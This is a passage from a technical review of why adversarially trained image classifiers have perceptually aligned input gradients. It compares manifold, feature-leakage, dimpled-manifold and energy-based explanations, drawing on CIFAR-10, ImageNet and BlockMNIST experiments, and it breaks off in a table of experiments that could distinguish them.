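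Removing the weight of 5 lowers a penalty on the gradient's squared length from 26 to 1 without changing any output on the data. Reducing the weight on the signal would also lower the penalty, but it would shrink the score that separates the classes. A classifier with a gradient of (1, 2, 0) makes mistakes because the distractor affects its answer, even though the gradient lies in the data plane. Fitting the labels is enough to remove the weight on the distractor.

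Ordinary gradient descent does not remove the weight of 5. In a linear classifier each weight's update is proportional to its input, and an input that is always zero leaves the weight at its random starting value. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer whose training data lie in a flat subspace. With high probability, the off-manifold gradient at any input in the subspace has a length of at least

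√( (share of neurons active) × (share of dimensions off the subspace) / 2 )

They calculate that 216 of the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 contain 95% of its variance. If half the neurons are active and the other 93% of dimensions are treated as outside the subspace, the bound on the gradient's size is 0.48. An input whose coordinates are about 1 in size has a length of about 55, so a gradient of this size suggests that a change much smaller than the input could reverse the network's answer.

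Melamed and colleagues also prove that such a change exists, but only for very narrow networks. With the CIFAR-10 figures, their condition allows about eight hidden neurons. They show that smaller starting weights, or an ℓ2 penalty on the weights, make the network more robust to changes that leave the subspace.

### The ideal classifier and its gradient

The split between signal and distractor in the example also applies to images. If the task is to tell cats from dogs, the animal is the signal, and the background is a distractor as long as both animals appear equally often in every setting. Srinivas and colleagues define the split with a mask that keeps the smallest set of pixels for which everything outside it is statistically independent of the label. The pixels inside the mask are the signal, and the signal manifold describes how they vary.

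Their second theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, an ideal classifier that knows exactly how probable each image is within each class. Let sᵢ be the score for class i, the gradient of the log probability density of images in that class. Following it makes an image more typical of the class. By Bayes' rule,

gradient of log p(class i | x) = sᵢ − Σ over all classes j of p(class j | x) · sⱼ

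With two classes, this simplifies to (1 − pᵢ)(sᵢ − sⱼ), where pᵢ is the probability of class i. Suppose the score for dogs is 3 along the signal and 2 along the distractor, while the score for cats is −1 along the signal and 2 along the distractor. If the classifier assigns the dog class a probability of 0.9, its gradient is 0.1 × (4, 0), or (0.4, 0). The distractor cancels because it has the same effect on how typical the image is of either class. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier lie on the signal manifold.

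Every class has zero probability away from the data manifold, so the ideal classifier is undefined there. The researchers therefore assume that a little noise spreads the data beyond the manifold, as in the models behind image generators. In the three-coordinate example, the noise in the third coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so it cancels just as the distractor does.

The cancellation in the proof requires the distractor to remain uninformative about the label even when the signal is known, which is a stronger condition than the definition provides. Suppose the label is 1 when two coordinates have the same sign and −1 when their signs differ. Each coordinate by itself is independent of the label, so one of them can count as a distractor under the definition, but the ideal classifier needs both. Backgrounds in a well-mixed set of cat and dog photographs probably meet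 the stronger condition.

Srinivas and colleagues connect the theorem to perception by proposing that gradients look aligned to people if and only if they lie on the signal manifold. The faint checkerboard described earlier, which differs between dog and cat photographs, is a counterexample. It predicts the label, so it belongs to the signal, and the ideal classifier's gradient would contain it even though viewers hardly notice it. Some tasks have no distractor. In ordinary digit images the whole digit predicts the label, and with many diverse classes the background is informative too. Srinivas and colleagues accept that gradients in such cases would not single out an object.

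### Why a uniform penalty might act mainly off the manifold

Robust training treats all directions alike. A penalty on the gradient, for instance, gives the training objective

loss on the labels + λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖²

Srinivas and colleagues argue that the labels break this symmetry. All training images lie on the manifold, so a network needs some on-manifold sensitivity to tell the classes apart. Reducing ‖g_on‖ therefore conflicts with minimizing the first term, while reducing ‖g_off‖ does not. As λ grows, the off-manifold part should shrink first, followed by the on-manifold part and, with it, accuracy. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget should act similarly, because the attack changes the output by about ε‖g‖.

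This argument can be proved for a linear model. With squared error and an ℓ2 penalty, the best weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs, so they can't point outside the subspace that the inputs span. For deep networks, Srinivas and colleagues have to assume that training can adjust the two parts of the gradient independently, although the same weights determine both. They acknowledge having no rigorous explanation of why robust training leads to off-manifold robustness, and rely on experiments for that step.

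The argument also predicts cleaner gradients from ℓ2 training than from ℓ∞ training. Suppose all inputs are multiples of (1, 0.5) and a linear classifier must output 1 at (1, 0.5). The weight vector with the smallest ℓ2 norm is (0.8, 0.4), which points along the data. Training against ℓ∞ attacks penalises the ℓ1 norm instead, and the vector with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (1, 0), which has a fifth of its squared ℓ2 length off the data manifold.

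A deeper problem is deciding where the manifold ends. In the earlier model of two Gaussian clouds by Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary training finds the ideal classifier, and robust training moves the gradient away from the ideal classifier's gradient. In the account of Srinivas and colleagues, robust training moves the gradient towards the ideal classifier's. The two results are compatible because the Gaussian inputs vary at least a little in every direction, so no direction is off the manifold and even a coordinate with a variance of 0.01 counts as signal.

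Photographs fall between these cases. Melamed and colleagues calculated that 98 directions contain 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, the next 118 add another 5%, and the remaining 2,856 share the last 5%. These figures show no clear boundary between directions in which images vary slightly and those in which they don't vary at all.

### Measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Srinivas and colleagues tested the account on ResNet18 networks, which are smaller than ResNet-50. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including a gradient penalty, random noise and ℓ2 adversarial training, each at many strengths. They estimated the tangent space at each image with an autoencoder whose narrowest layer had 128 units. Then they applied random changes to the images, some within this space and some perpendicular to it, and measured how much each kind affected the networks' outputs.

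With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. As the training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily and became lower than on-manifold sensitivity, which stayed roughly constant. On-manifold sensitivity fell only with much stronger training, and accuracy then dropped steeply. The pattern was similar for all the training methods, as expected from the argument about the uniform penalty.

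This reversal shows that robust training shifts gradients towards the estimated manifold, but the gradients could still lie mostly outside it. The experiment used perturbations of a fixed length, which were spread over 2,944 dimensions off the manifold but only 128 on it. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, the network would react equally to both kinds of perturbation, although only about 4% of the gradient's squared length would lie on the manifold. For that share to reach half, the on-manifold reaction would have to be about 4.8 times the off-manifold one.

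The next measurement replaced human judgement of the gradients with a number. Ideally, Srinivas and colleagues would have compared each network's gradient with that of the ideal classifier, but nobody has such a classifier for photographs. They used a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. From such a model one can estimate the score:

score at x ≈ (denoised version of x − x) / σ²

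Here σ is the noise level the model assumes. They displayed the score and the gradient as images and compared them with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which passes two images through AlexNet, an early image classifier, and compares the resulting activations. In earlier research, LPIPS agreed well with human judgements of similarity.

On CIFAR-10, the similarity between gradient and score rose as robust training got stronger, peaked at an intermediate strength and then fell. Similarity also rose with robustness on full-size ImageNet, where the team used adversarially trained networks published by others. On a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the team trained some networks with much larger budgets, and both accuracy and similarity declined.

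From these curves they distinguish three regimes. In the weak regime, a network is accurate but still sensitive to off-manifold changes, and its gradients look noisy. In the "Bayes-aligned" regime, it is accurate and relatively insensitive to such changes, and its gradients look most like the score. In the excessive regime, it has also lost sensitivity to realistic changes, which lowers its accuracy and makes its gradients less legible. Tramèr and colleagues had found this excessive insensitivity on digits, where robust networks did not respond to changes that altered what people saw.

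The peak rules out the idea that more robustness always means better alignment. The evidence that off-manifold robustness is responsible is weaker, because the networks differ in training strength, which changes total sensitivity, accuracy and features all at once. A stricter test would vary off-manifold sensitivity while keeping overall robustness fixed.

The score is also an imperfect stand-in, as Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge. It reflects everything that makes an image probable, including its background, whereas the ideal classifier's gradient should contain only the signal. A gradient that correctly ignored the background could therefore resemble the score less than one that included it. Srinivas and colleagues also chose the noise levels that made the score look best to people, though they did so before measuring similarity.

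### Controlled tests with a known distractor

In photographs, nobody knows exactly which pixels carry information about the class. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, avoided this problem by building a dataset, BlockMNIST. Each image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same pattern of lines in every image. The digit appears at the top or the bottom at random.

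Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking out the uninformative block changed almost none of their predictions, so their predictions evidently depended on the digit. Yet the gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit. This held for a ResNet18 and a simpler, fully connected network.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient at one image was highlighting places where other images had their digits, an effect they named feature leakage. They tested this by always putting the digit at the top. Standard networks trained on these images had gradients that highlighted the digit and were almost blank in the lower block.

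They also proved that it occurs in a simplified version of the data. Each input is a row of blocks, where one block in the first half carries the label and the others contain only weak noise. The theorem covers a very wide network with one hidden layer and describes a classifier with the largest possible margin, which gradient descent is known to approach if it converges in this setting. At every input, the classifier's gradient is equally strong on every block in the first half and zero on every block in the second half. The gradient therefore doesn't show which block in the first half carries the label in a given input.

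In this result, the large-margin classifier avoids only one of two kinds of unwanted gradient. It has no gradient on blocks that never carry information, so it avoids the problem of the weight of 5 in the three-coordinate example. Leakage remains because the other blocks in the first half are useful for other inputs, even though changing one of them at this input leads away from realistic data. We therefore shouldn't expect weight decay, the usual ℓ2 penalty on weights, to remove all off-manifold gradient. Shah and colleagues trained their image networks with weight decay, and the standard ones still had poor gradients.

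In a simulation with ten coordinates and no noise, one of the first five coordinates equalled the label, 1 or −1, and the rest were zero. A standard network spread its gradient over all five, as the theorem predicts. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks of size up to 0.35 had a nonzero gradient only on the coordinate that equalled the label.

A short calculation suggests why. If a linear classifier gives each of the five coordinates a weight of 1, its score is 1, and the attack lowers it by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, which reverses the answer. A network that treats any value between −0.5 and 0.5 as zero can withstand the same attack, because the informative coordinate keeps a size of at least 0.65, while the others reach at most 0.35 and have no effect. At an unaltered input, this network's gradient is nonzero only on the informative coordinate. Such thresholds also made networks robust in *Feature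 Purification*, so the purification and manifold views predict the same outcome here. Shah and colleagues left open how adversarial training suppresses leakage.

They also compared gradients on photographs without judging them by eye. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, kept a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels, blanked out the rest, and trained a new network on the result. They did the same with the bottom-ranked pixels and compared the accuracies. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest when less than 40% of the image was kept. For robust networks, the top-ranked pixels were more useful, and larger training budgets widened the gap. The gradients of robust networks therefore look better and are also a better guide to which pixels are useful.

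Srinivas and colleagues adapted BlockMNIST, using the letter "A" as the distractor above or below each digit, and added noise to either the digit or the letter. A standard ResNet18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the relative difference was much larger for an adversarially trained ResNet18.

They interpret this as evidence that robust gradients follow the signal manifold. But the letter is identical in every image, as is the pattern of lines in BlockMNIST. Adding noise to either produces an image unlike any in the dataset, so the image leaves the data manifold as well as the signal manifold. To distinguish between the two manifolds, the distractor would have to vary as real backgrounds do, for example by using a different letter in each image. A network whose gradients followed only the data manifold could then still respond when one letter changed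 into another.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) offer a rival geometric account in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. It focuses on the decision boundary, the surface where a network's answer changes. They claim that in ordinary training the boundary first moves very close to the whole image manifold, then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. A steep gradient perpendicular to the manifold makes this easier, because a shallow dimple is then enough to produce a confident answer. It also lets an attacker change the answer with a short step off the manifold. They observed both phases in small networks trained on points along a line or in a plane.

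On image datasets, they estimated the manifold with autoencoders and split adversarial changes into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. The approximate shares below are the inverse squares of their average length ratios. The last column shows how much of the change in class scores remained when they applied only the on-manifold part.

| | On-manifold share of a random direction | On-manifold share of the attack | Effect of the on-manifold part |
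|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 2.0% | 7.4% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 4% |
| ImageNet | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2% |

Attacks on standard networks thus change images almost entirely in off-manifold directions, but so would a random step, because nearly all dimensions are off the manifold. Only on CIFAR-10 did the attack point off the manifold more than chance would predict. These figures fit a network whose gradient is largely unrelated to the manifold at least as well as they fit one whose gradient has come to point away from it through training.

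The on-manifold part of the attack was small but looked meaningful. When the attack turned an 8 into a 2, this part opened the loops of the 8, and when it turned a plane into a ship, this part coloured the grass blue. Attacks restricted to the manifold gave similar pictures on digits and CIFAR-10, but had to move the image about four to six times as far as unrestricted attacks. On ImageNet the changes were too faint to see clearly. A standard network's gradient may therefore contain recognisable content that is obscured by a much larger off-manifold part.

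In this model, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples. The boundary moves further away off the manifold but stays about as far away along it, so the gradient tilts towards the manifold. On CIFAR-10, the average distances to an adversarial example were 0.305 off the manifold and 1.87 along it. If the boundary were flat nearby, these distances would put about 3% of the gradient's squared length on the manifold, and tripling the off-manifold distance would raise this to about 19%. These percentages are only illustrative, because Shamir and colleagues demonstrated the deepening in a network with three inputs and did not measure it in robust image networks.

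Srinivas and Shamir therefore agree about how the gradient changes but disagree with the selection view about how much the network changes. Ilyas and colleagues hold that robust training makes a network rely on different patterns, while Shamir and colleagues hold that it learns nearly the same boundary with deeper dimples, a difference that mostly affects the local gradient. Shamir and colleagues also explain geometrically why networks trained on adversarially altered and relabelled images still classify ordinary images well, a result central to the selection view. Suppose the boundary passes just below each cat image. The attack moves the image below the boundary, and the moved image gets a different label. A new network then places its boundary just above the moved image, which leaves the original cat on the correct side.

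They describe the two accounts as complementary, with off-manifold directions corresponding to non-robust features. This correspondence fails for the checkerboard, which appears in every photograph of the two classes and so would count as part of the manifold. The dimple model also does not explain why the recognisable content becomes less visible again after excessive robust training.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

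Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, attribute vulnerability partly to ordinary training's failure to converge in directions off the data manifold. They report that longer training, or optimisation methods that use the curvature of the loss, made networks significantly more robust without adversarial training. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, suppressed the gain. One could test the manifold view by checking whether these more robust networks also have clearer gradients, as they should if off-manifold sensitivity is what makes gradients illegible.

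Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) question whether a manifold is the right description when data are scarce. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, they study networks whose gradient at each training point is a multiple of that point. They prove that this arrangement is locally the most robust, provided that the constant offset in the network's output stays small relative to its gradient. Near an input x, the output is roughly g·x plus the offset, where g is the gradient, and the distance to the decision boundary is this output divided by ‖g‖. For a gradient of fixed length, g·x is largest when g points along x.

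In their experiments, adding more altered copies of the images reduced this alignment in a network trained on a subset of MNIST. Among networks trained robustly on a fixed number of CIFAR-10 images, larger ones showed more alignment. This alignment might also explain why robust gradients look like pictures, since a gradient proportional to a photograph would look like that photograph. Such a gradient would also include the background, which the signal manifold excludes, so measuring how strongly robust gradients respond to backgrounds could help distinguish the two accounts. However, a gradient of this kind would not show how to add a dog to an image that has none.

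*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) searches for realistic changes to an image that would alter a classifier's answer. It uses the off-manifold account to justify measuring perceptual distance between images with adversarially trained ImageNet networks. This justification has the same gap that Srinivas and colleagues acknowledged. Their theorem applies to networks that are already more robust off the manifold, and it does not show that adversarial training produces such networks.

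Privacy research provides further evidence. A model inversion attack uses a trained network to reconstruct what its training data looked like, such as the face of a person the network can identify. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that the gradients used in these attacks generally show more recognisable structure in more robust networks, and that in adversarially trained networks they trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. This extends the visual evidence to faces but does not measure how much of the gradient lies on a manifold.

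*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) takes a more direct approach by adding a term to ordinary training that pulls input gradients towards a tangent space, estimated with the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Networks whose loss gradients lay closer to the manifold of the attacker's image generator were more vulnerable to inversion. The added term changes the gradient's direction without training on attacked images, so it could provide the control missing from the experiments of Srinivas and colleagues. One could compare how recognisable the gradients are in such a network and in an adversarially trained one with the same overall sensitivity.

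## The view that a robust classifier implicitly models the images

The manifold view describes how a robust network responds close to a real image. A more ambitious explanation is that the network has implicitly learned how probable whole images are. This would fit Srinivas and colleagues' finding that robust gradients resemble a diffusion model's score. The main evidence for this explanation is that robust classifiers can generate images.

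### Making images with one classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks with an ℓ2 budget and used them for tasks that normally require purpose-built generators. To make an image of a given class, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the training images of that class and drew a starting image from it. This image has colours and a layout typical of the class, but no clear object. They then ran the same gradient search as in adversarial training, but with steps that lower the loss for the chosen class. The search stayed within a fixed ℓ2 distance of the starting image.

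For ImageNet, they took 60 steps of length 1 and allowed a distance of 40, although the network had trained against changes of at most 3. For CIFAR-10, they allowed a distance of 30, which is 60 times the training limit of 0.5.

Small variations on this procedure also filled in missing patches, turned horses into zebras and sketches into pictures, and enlarged small images. The patch-filling version lowered the loss for the correct class while penalising changes outside the patch. The enlarged images looked sharper than those from bicubic interpolation, a standard resizing method, but were hardly closer to the originals (21.53 against 21.30 decibels on a common measure of pixel accuracy).

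They scored the generated images with the Inception Score, which is high if a separate classifier assigns each image confidently to one class and the images cover many classes. The comparison was with two generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones:

| Inception Score | Real images | BigGAN | WGAN-GP | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
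| CIFAR-10 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet | 331.9 | 233.1 | 11.6 | 259.0 |

On ImageNet the robust classifier got a better Inception Score than BigGAN, then the state of the art, even though it classified only 45% of images correctly. But it did worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images inside a classifier. Its FID was 36.0 and BigGAN's was 7.4, and lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the high Inception Score. The robust classifier's images are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer between networks, so they probably make the scoring classifier confident too, which raises the score.

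### Reading class scores as log probabilities

A classifier's raw class scores are called logits. The softmax function turns the logits f₁(x), f₂(x), … into class probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp f_y(x) / Σ over k of exp f_k(x)

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed that the same logits can also define a probability density over images. An energy-based model gives every image a number E(x), its energy, and sets p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z. Low energy means high probability, and Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. If one treats each logit as the log probability of an image and a label together, up to that constant, then

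log p(x, y) = f_y(x) − log Z

log p(x) = log Σ exp f_k(x) − log Z

The sum in the second line runs over all classes, and its logarithm is called the log-sum-exp of the logits. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the logarithm of the softmax formula, so this reading does not change the classifier's predictions.

It does not follow that the density is a good one. Suppose each input is a single number, and two equally common classes, A and B, have normal distributions with variance 1 centred at 1 and −1. Two classifiers could use these logits:

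| | Logit of A | Logit of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | x | −x | 2x |
| Second classifier | −½(x − 1)² | −½(x + 1)² | 2x |

Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so the two classifiers give the same probabilities for every input, and both make the best possible predictions. The second classifier's logits also give the true log densities of both classes, up to a constant. Following the gradient of its A logit leads to x = 1, the most typical member of A, while following the gradient of the first classifier's A logit increases x without limit. At x = 3, both classifiers give A a probability of 99.8%, but the gradients of their A logits point in opposite directions (1 for the first and −2 for the second).

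The second classifier is the first with the function −½(x² + 1) added to both logits. Adding any function g(x) to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp g(x), which cancels, so the class probabilities stay the same. Grathwohl and colleagues use this freedom to represent the density in the logits. It also means that classification accuracy alone can't determine the gradient of a logit. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) examines the consequence for explanations based on gradients.

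Adding g(x) to every logit doesn't change the gradient of the loss, because the loss depends only on the class probabilities, where g(x) cancels. The argument therefore applies to logit gradients and not to the loss gradients that Tsipras and colleagues displayed. Still, if a robust network's logits do describe how probable images are, the network must have learned this from something other than correct labels.

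### Adversarial examples as negative samples

Networks trained as energy-based models learn the density by comparing real images with "negative" samples, which are images to which the model currently assigns high probability. Each update lowers the energy of the real images and raises the energy of the negative samples. Grathwohl and colleagues obtain these samples by Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves an image down the energy gradient and adds a little noise. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes a variant called contrastive divergence, in which the search for negative samples starts from real images.

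Grathwohl and colleagues noted that this resembles adversarial training but derived nothing from the similarity. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, used it to explain the generated images. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) proposed one probabilistic framework for adversarial training and sampling, with or without labels.

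The connection is easiest to see in the notation of Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*. They write the usual classification loss, the cross-entropy, as a difference of two energies:

loss = E(x, y) − E(x)

Here E(x, y) = −f_y(x) is the energy of the image together with its correct label, and E(x) is minus the log-sum-exp. The argument then runs as follows:

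1. The attack raises the loss. It can do so by raising E(x, y), which makes the image fit its label less well, or by lowering E(x), which makes the image more probable according to the network.
2. The training update lowers the loss on the attacked image, which tends to lower E(x, y) and raise E(x) there.
3. The attacked image therefore acts as a negative sample. Over many updates, the network should lose the low-energy points that attacks find next to real images.
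4. What remains is an energy that is low and flat around real images. Zhu and colleagues consider this the key to generating images.

A small calculation supports the second step, but attacks produce negative samples only when they greatly lower the probability of the correct class. A gradient step on the loss raises the correct logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class, and lowers each other logit in proportion to its own class's probability. Suppose an attack has left the correct class with a probability of 0.2 and two wrong classes with 0.7 and 0.1. If training could adjust the three logits directly, a small step of size η would raise E(x) by 0.34η, as training does for a negative sample. If the attack had failed and the probabilities were 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, the same step would lower E(x) by 0.08η.

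### What the adversarial loss leaves open

The rewritten loss is exact, but treating attacked images as samples from the model is an analogy. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains when a learned energy recovers the true density in a related method, where a generator supplies the negative samples. The generator needs an entropy term to keep its samples spread out, whereas an adversarial attack is a search for the most damaging change and has no such term.

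Attacked images also stay close to real ones. On CIFAR-10, Santurkar's network trained on images at most 0.5 away from a photograph, so training did not directly raise the energy of images 10 or 30 away. Grathwohl and colleagues start many of their sampling chains from pure noise and continue them from one update to the next, which gives the network negative samples far from the data.

A more basic problem is that the adversarial loss, like the ordinary loss, depends only on class probabilities. Adding g(x) to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, even at an attacked image. The two classifiers in the example above therefore have the same loss under every attack, although only one of them models the data. The adversarial objective thus can't supply the missing constraint. If a robust network does model the density, it must be because of its design or the way gradient descent finds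 its weights.

Some algebra suggests what gradient descent does here. Averaging the logarithm of the softmax formula over all classes and rearranging gives

−E(x) = average logit − average of log p(k | x)

The second term measures confidence, because it grows as the network gives the other classes probabilities closer to zero. Adding g(x) changes only the first term. The gradients of the loss with respect to the logits always sum to zero, so in a network with a linear last layer, plain gradient descent leaves the average of the class weight vectors unchanged, and weight decay shrinks it. The average logit then tends towards a constant, and the energy of an image becomes mostly a measure of the network's confidence. Santurkar and colleagues trained all their networks with weight decay.

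Their method of generating images doesn't use the density anyway. It lowers the classification loss, which means raising log p(y | x), and g(x) also cancels from that. A sampler for the energy-based model would instead follow the gradient of log p(x, y) and add noise. The difference matters even if the classifier's density is perfect. In the one-dimensional example, raising log p(A | x) pushes the input past 1 and on towards infinity, because larger numbers are stronger evidence for class A even as they become less typical of it.

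In one failure that Santurkar and colleagues report, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks to tell horses from zebras appeared to associate horses with blue sky. When it was used to turn zebras into horses, the results did not look plausible. Blue sky may well separate the two sets of photographs, but adding more of it does not make a picture more typical of a horse, which seems to be why the results were poor.

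### Measurements of the energy

Mirza and colleagues measured how attacks change E(x). In standard networks trained on CIFAR-10, the energy fell steeply as an untargeted PGD attack took more steps, until the attacked images had lower energy than real photographs, and so higher probability under the network's implicit density. Beadini and Masi (2022) had already reported this effect. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class raised the energy instead.

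They also examined the best-performing networks on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. All had a smooth energy near real images, and the gap between the energies of an image and its attacked copy tended to be smaller in more robust networks. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, followed this gap during training. Attacked images usually had about the same energy as the originals, except when training failed in one of two ways:

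- In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones. The energy gap rose sharply at the same moment.
- In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack gets worse on new images as training continues. The gap diverged here too, but it stayed near zero under TRADES, a version of adversarial training that suffers less from the problem.

Adding a penalty on the energy gap reduced both kinds of failure on several benchmarks. The energy is useful for diagnosing and improving adversarial training.

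These measurements are weaker evidence that robust networks model images. If an attack leaves all the class probabilities and the average logit unchanged, the energy can't change either. A small energy gap may therefore show little more than that the network is robust. Confidence may also explain the effect of untargeted attacks, since they make the network extremely confident in a wrong answer, which lowers the energy. A targeted attack gains little once the network accepts the target class, so it may leave the network less confident than it was on the original photograph. Measuring the average logit separately from the confidence term would show how much of each effect comes from something other than confidence.

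Smoothness also puts few constraints on what a generated image should look like. An energy with the same value everywhere is perfectly smooth but has no gradient to follow. To predict recognisable images, the theory has to explain why the energy falls as an image gains a dog's ears rather than as it changes in some other way, and flatness around real photographs does not explain that.

### Robust classifiers and trained generative models

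If adversarial training teaches a network the density of images, that network should be similar to one trained for that purpose. Grathwohl and colleagues built the Joint Energy-based Model (JEM) by training one classifier both to label images and to model their density. On CIFAR-10 it classified 92.9% of images correctly and had an Inception Score of 8.76, compared with 7.5 for Santurkar's robust classifier. But JEM's score covers only the 10% of its generated images with the highest class probabilities. When all images were included and no class was specified, the score was about 7.8, close to the robust classifier's. Zhu and colleagues reached 8.80 by adding energy-based training to adversarial training.

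The networks differ more clearly when the starting image is pure noise. Grathwohl and colleagues changed noise images until each network gave the class "car" a probability above 90%. With the standard network, the resulting images were still unstructured noise. With the robust network, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, they had some structure but did not look real. With JEM, they showed parts of cars and other properties of natural images. The robust network's intermediate result is what one would expect if its training had shaped its responses only near photographs.

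This suggests that the starting images contribute a good deal to Santurkar's results, because they already have colours and a layout typical of the class. Engstrom and colleagues did recover recognisable images from noise, but they matched a whole representation, which specifies far more about a picture than a class label does. In 2025, Mirza and colleagues found that robust classifiers are limited in how well they can generate images that are both high in quality and varied. The researchers improved both quality and variety by computing better starting images from the main directions of variation among similar images of a class, and by adapting when image generation stops.

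JEM was not a strong generative model either. Its FID on CIFAR-10, where lower is better, was 38.4, compared with about 25 for models of the time built only to generate images, and its training regularly diverged. Its density was also worse than an ordinary classifier's confidence at separating CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers, scoring 0.67 against 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. JEM's density did better when the other pictures were faces, scoring 0.75 against the classifier's 0.62.

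More recent work mostly doesn't rely on robust classifiers alone to generate images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses a robust classifier to steer a diffusion model, which generates the images. In *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) credit robust classifiers with classification, robustness and explanation, but not with generation. They use ideas from adversarial training to stabilize the generative part of a joint model, which turns the analogy between attacks and negative samples into a training method. Its success would show that adversarial search can help train a density model when learning a density is part of the objective, which it isn't in ordinary adversarial training.

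Learning to model images evidently makes a classifier more robust, and this claim has better support than its converse. Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models*, trained energy-based models without any attacks and reported that they resisted ℓ∞ attacks larger than 13 brightness levels better than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. But their model classified only 49.6% of unaltered images correctly, and its defence included a step that cleans up each image before classification, whose gradients the attacker could not access. Grathwohl and colleagues gave the attacker this access when they tested JEM. Even without any clean-up, JEM was considerably more robust than a standard network, but it fell short of adversarial training at many attack sizes. These results agree with the finding of Ganz and colleagues that training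 for aligned gradients makes a classifier robust, but they do not establish that a robust classifier models images.

### Robust features as a measure of distance

Robust networks can help make realistic images without modelling a probability density over images. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* generates images with StyleGAN, a separate network, and uses a robust ResNet-50 only to measure how different two images are. This distance is a weighted sum of squared differences between the ResNet's activations for the two images in several layers.

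The method shows what changes to a photograph of a cat would make a classifier call it a dog. It starts with a path of generated images from the cat to a dog photograph, and adjusts the images in between so that the robust network's activations change as smoothly as possible. It then lets the end of the path move back towards the original cat, as long as the classifier still labels the end image a dog. The method minimises a quantity along the path that is also called an energy, but this energy measures change between neighbouring images and is unrelated to probability.

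On a dataset of animal faces, the resulting images had an FID of 8.3, compared with 12.7 for the best of four earlier methods. The gap widened to 9.1 against 28.3 when the FID used a robust network's features, but that measure favours a method that optimises robust features. The earlier methods also searched differently, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the robust network. A simpler comparison isolates it by drawing paths between the same two images with the same generator and changing only the distance measure. Pixel distances gave incoherent blends, distances based on a standard ResNet-50 gave better transitions that still faded and jumped, and distances based on a robust ResNet-50 gave smooth transitions. These differences were judged by eye.

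StyleGAN makes these pictures realistic, and the classifiers being explained are standard. The robust network measures how large the differences between images are. To do this, it needs features that respond to visible content, but it doesn't need to estimate how probable each image is.

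## Experiments that separate the explanations

All four families can explain why robust networks have recognisable gradients, so two other questions are more useful for choosing between them. The first is whether adversarial training removes patterns in the data or defects in a particular network. The second is whether gradients become recognisable because of robustness itself or because of some other effect of adversarial training. The table lists the experimental results we would expect under each family. Most entries are inferences from the models described above, not predictions that researchers published in advance.

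| Experiment | Selection of robust patterns | Cleaner internal features | Off-manifold robustness | Implicit image model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on attacked images, labelled with the class the attacker aimed at | Network learns the real classes from predictive patterns in the attacks | Network learns the real classes from traces of real features in the attacks | Possible, from the attack's small on-manifold part or the shape of the boundary | No clear prediction |
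| Look for attacks that fool only one network | They teach a new network nothing | Rare if networks share a mixture, common if they arrange features differently | Common, because off-manifold weights differ between networks | No clear prediction |
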